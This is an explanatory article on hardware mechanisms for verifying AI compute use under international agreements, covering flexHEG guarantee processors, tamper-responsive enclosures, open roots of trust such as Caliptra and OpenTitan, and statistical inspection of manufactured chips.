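Two governments inspecting each other's AI data centres would still need someone to supply the chips that produce the evidence. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and whoever holds their root keys can forge attestations. Gloria Z, who wrote MIRI's post on TEEs as a fellow and doesn't speak for the institute, considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept. She thinks a treaty that relied only on vendors based in one country would probably be unacceptable.

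An outside auditor could visit the vendors' factories, but every state would have to trust the auditor. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) judge that it would be extremely difficult to find an auditor that all the major powers would trust with such access. They conclude that every party must be able to inspect the part of the machine that makes the guarantee. An AI developer faces a milder version of this problem when it rents accelerators designed by a competitor.

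### An open guard beside a closed chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) proposal has two parts. A guarantee processor, a small open-source computer beside the accelerator, checks how the accelerator is used and signs statements about that use. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends an interlock, in which the guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The accelerator can remain a black box, so NVIDIA would not have to publish its GPU designs. The guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the work to check that the accelerator calculates what its owner claims.

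The owner could then prove, for example, that it trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Counting them across many chips is harder than it sounds. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Each interlock therefore keeps a separate count for every chip and attaches the whole list to the data it sends. When it receives a list, it updates each count:

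count = max(own record, received record)

A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 MB.

A developer could try to evade a limit on operations per training run by stopping the run, saving the model and loading it again as if it were new outside data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors vouch for outside data, or that the interlock accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

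Publishing the guarantee processor's design would achieve little if one party could replace its software later. The processor would therefore accept an update only if an agreed number of parties, such as five states out of seven, had signed it.

### A case that resists its owner

The enclosure has to stop people who own the machine and have plenty of time. How strong it must be depends on the promise:

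- **Tamper-evident** enclosures show that somebody has opened them. Seals and cameras may be enough to support claims about past use, because a party that wants to cheat secretly has to avoid leaving evidence.
- **Tamper-responsive** enclosures erase the keys or destroy the chip when somebody breaks in. Promises about future use need this protection, because a party that openly abandons an agreement doesn't care about a broken seal.

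One enclosure design embeds a conductive mesh in its walls and measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts it. The enclosure could then ruin the chip with a surge of voltage or, more experimentally, burn it with a small charge of nanothermite. It must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is easier to build, but one break-in then exposes many accelerators, and technicians can't easily replace a failed part. The enclosure would have to cover the main processor's memory as well as the accelerator to block the cheap interposers that defeated TDX.

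Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices with the highest American rating for physical protection, sold by IBM and Private Machines. The makers publish little about how the protections work, because secrecy is common practice in this field. This is a problem for a proposal based on openness, since a rival state with the drawings could practise attacks on its own copies. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably already defeat the best existing enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists protection against such attackers as an unsolved research problem.

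### From software to new chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build the system:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in existing TEEs | Needs no new hardware | Can verify how a chip was used, but can't stop its owner from running something else | Near term |
| Firmware update | Works on installed chips | Needs the manufacturer's signature, and outsiders can't easily audit it on a closed chip | 2–4 years, if integration is easy |
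| Added hardware | Outsiders can develop much of it | An attacker can separate it from the accelerator more easily | 2–4 years, if integration is easy |
| Hardware built into the accelerator | Best security and access to data | Needs a new chip design | 3.7–7.9 years |

The last estimate combines the one to four years needed to change the leading designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years it takes for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier. This period begins only when the manufacturer starts work.

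For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing or reprogramming the network card, which already handles the traffic between servers. Some cards also have the encryption hardware that an interlock needs. Encrypting everything an H100 sends over PCIe would take computing equal to about 0.5% of the GPU's capacity, compared with 3% for NVLink and 11% for its memory. But a network card can't monitor all the traffic inside a server, so it would give a less complete view than hardware inside the accelerator.

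Petrie and Aarne estimate 2–10 person-years of work for a tamper-evident enclosure and 10–40 to design an open guarantee processor. A system for logging the accelerator's calculations would take about 24 more, and the automatic checks at least 14. These estimates are modest for the chip industry, but they exclude the work of fitting the parts together. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but even the easy route would finish between 2027 and 2029 if work began when their report came out in April 2025.

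*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees, and that the plan needs cooperation from NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. So an open design would still depend on a few private companies.

### What Caliptra and OpenTitan make public

Chip companies are already opening a much smaller part of the hardware. Caliptra is a root of trust built into a chip. It gives the chip an identity, measures its firmware and signs attestations. NCC Group reviewed an early version. Caliptra now reuses some components from OpenTitan, which began as a separate security chip.

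These designs reduce what has to stay secret. Anyone can read the circuits and code that handle identity and measurement, while the device's private keys stay hidden and the company keeps the rest of its processor or accelerator confidential. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) lists the complete Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. The project also publishes its tests and their results.

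Some products have reached customers, but many of the public statements are only plans:

| Product | Open design | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chromebooks, with a chip made by Nuvoton | OpenTitan | On sale by March 2026 |
| Google's data centres | OpenTitan | Google expected to deploy it later in 2026 |
| Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips, and AMD's server chips | Caliptra | The companies have committed to including it |
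| Axiado's control chip for servers | Caliptra | Axiado says its design includes it |

The first two rows come from Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), and the third comes from the CHIPS Alliance, the Linux Foundation group that hosts Caliptra. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists OpenTitan and Caliptra among the open-source projects that Google uses in its security hardware. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra but names no chips. NVIDIA helped found the Caliptra project, but that doesn't show that a particular NVIDIA GPU contains the design, so a developer should ask about the exact model.

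Even in a chip that contains Caliptra, important parts remain closed. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of slides, shows that the chip company supplies the memory, the fuses that hold secrets and the source of random noise on which the keys depend. In one arrangement, the chip's own root of trust also measures other firmware and passes the results to Caliptra. If that closed component passed on a false result, Caliptra would sign it. Version 2.0 offers an alternative in which Caliptra itself loads the firmware for the controller that manages the rest of the chip.

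Openness doesn't make the project neutral either. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese company could read the design and build its own version but could not outvote these four American companies on the official one.

Vendors may lose a little of their control over device identity. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification that lets data centre operators and their tenants install their own certificates on a device, independently of the vendor's. Before issuing a certificate, the operator checks that the key it certifies belongs to an attested device. That check still depends on the vendor, so a vendor that had certified a fake device could deceive the operator too.

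### Does the chip match the drawings?

Anyone can check reproducible software by compiling it and comparing hashes, but that check doesn't work on a chip, and an altered chip could still report the expected measurements.

Inspectors can instead cut open a sample of chips, scan the layers and compare them with the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this comparison as an unsolved research problem. Chip designers describe in code what the circuits should do, and an inspector has to work out whether millions of physical shapes do the same thing.

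Sampling has a limit even if the scans are perfect. If a fraction p of the chips are altered and inspectors choose n at random from a large stock, the chance of missing every altered chip is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose inspectors destroy 300 chips from a stock of 100,000 to examine them. They would miss every altered chip about 5% of the time if the factory had altered 1,000, but about 94% of the time if it had altered only 20. Sampling therefore works much better for an agreement about large training runs, where cheating requires many chips, than for a customer who fears one doctored server.

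Petrie and Aarne offer two ways to depend less on scanning. The guarantee processor could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits its user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect, and no one at the factory can predict exactly where each function will go. Or three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could do the same work and act on the majority's answer. One dishonest manufacturer then couldn't fake a result, though its processor might still sabotage the machine. Petrie and colleagues also propose that the parties to an agreement monitor the factories.

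Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes laboratory attacks on finished OpenTitan chips that led to several improvements. These tests are good evidence of how well the design resists attack, but they can't show that Nuvoton made every later chip the same way.

A published design also doesn't show whether the factory kept a copy of the keys. MIRI's post suggests physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny variations in each chip, so the factory doesn't have to choose a key and write it into the chip. Someone must still certify that the resulting public key belongs to a genuine chip.

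### Is simplicity more important than openness?

Critics of open hardware argue that its supporters should focus on simplicity instead of openness, because a public design can still be too complicated for an auditor to understand. Anyone can read Linux's code, but auditing all of it is a huge task. Apple keeps much of macOS closed but makes it easier to secure by dropping old features and moving drivers out of the kernel. These critics also argue that hardware is easier to audit than Linux, because designers can't easily correct mistakes after manufacture and therefore have a strong reason to keep their designs simple.

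The point about simplicity is right, but it hardly counts against Caliptra, whose designers kept its scope minimal partly to make publication feasible. Outside readers also find problems in published code, such as the empty security check in the source code Apple released for Private Cloud Compute. A small root of trust may be simple, but the flaws in AMD's and Intel's TEEs suggest that a whole server processor isn't.

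The critics' second argument is that effective regulation of AI would need new legislation anyway, and that the legislation could require chip vendors to show their designs to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement. This would probably work well within one country, where the government can punish a vendor that hides something. It would do little to reassure a rival government, which can't compel the vendor and has no reason to trust experts the other side chose.

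However, a treaty could let each side send its own experts. Petrie and colleagues propose something similar for the first stage of an agreement, in which the parties share design documents and source code and investigate any suspicious design choice. Publishing all of this would also let smaller states and independent researchers check it, but the main parties could manage without that.

Some opponents reject privacy-preserving monitoring altogether because they expect governments to turn it into ordinary surveillance. An open design would let citizens see what the hardware can report, but it wouldn't determine who sets the rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge the potential for abuse and suggest requiring several states to approve any rule, or building devices that verify claims but don't enforce rules.

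### Which relationships need it?

An ordinary customer who wants to hide prompts from a cloud provider doesn't need open hardware, though an open root of trust would help. The chip vendor is usually a separate company with little to gain from reading the prompts, and an independent review can catch many of the mistakes in a closed root of trust.

Whether open hardware would help a developer keep its weights from a hostile state depends on how the state would get in. If the state would bribe a technician or seize a server, the developer needs a strong enclosure, because publishing the root of trust's design would not stop an interposer. If the state could compel the chip vendor, an open root of trust would help, but the state might need to alter only a few chips, and sampling would probably miss them. Requiring signatures from vendors in two countries may be a more practical defence.

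Parties to an international agreement need hardware that is open at least to each other, because neither can accept the other's vendor or reviewer. They also need to check the manufactured chips and share control of updates. Even then, an accurate attestation covers only the machine that produced it. In an example from MIRI's post, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner hides 1% of their capacity. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, the hidden capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations, a strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days.

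The accelerators themselves don't have to be open. Baker and colleagues describe network taps and power meters that both sides could vet and then attach to chips that one side distrusts. Some versions would work with existing chips, but engineers still have to develop much of the equipment and test it against determined attempts to cheat. States could start sooner with whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which require no new hardware.
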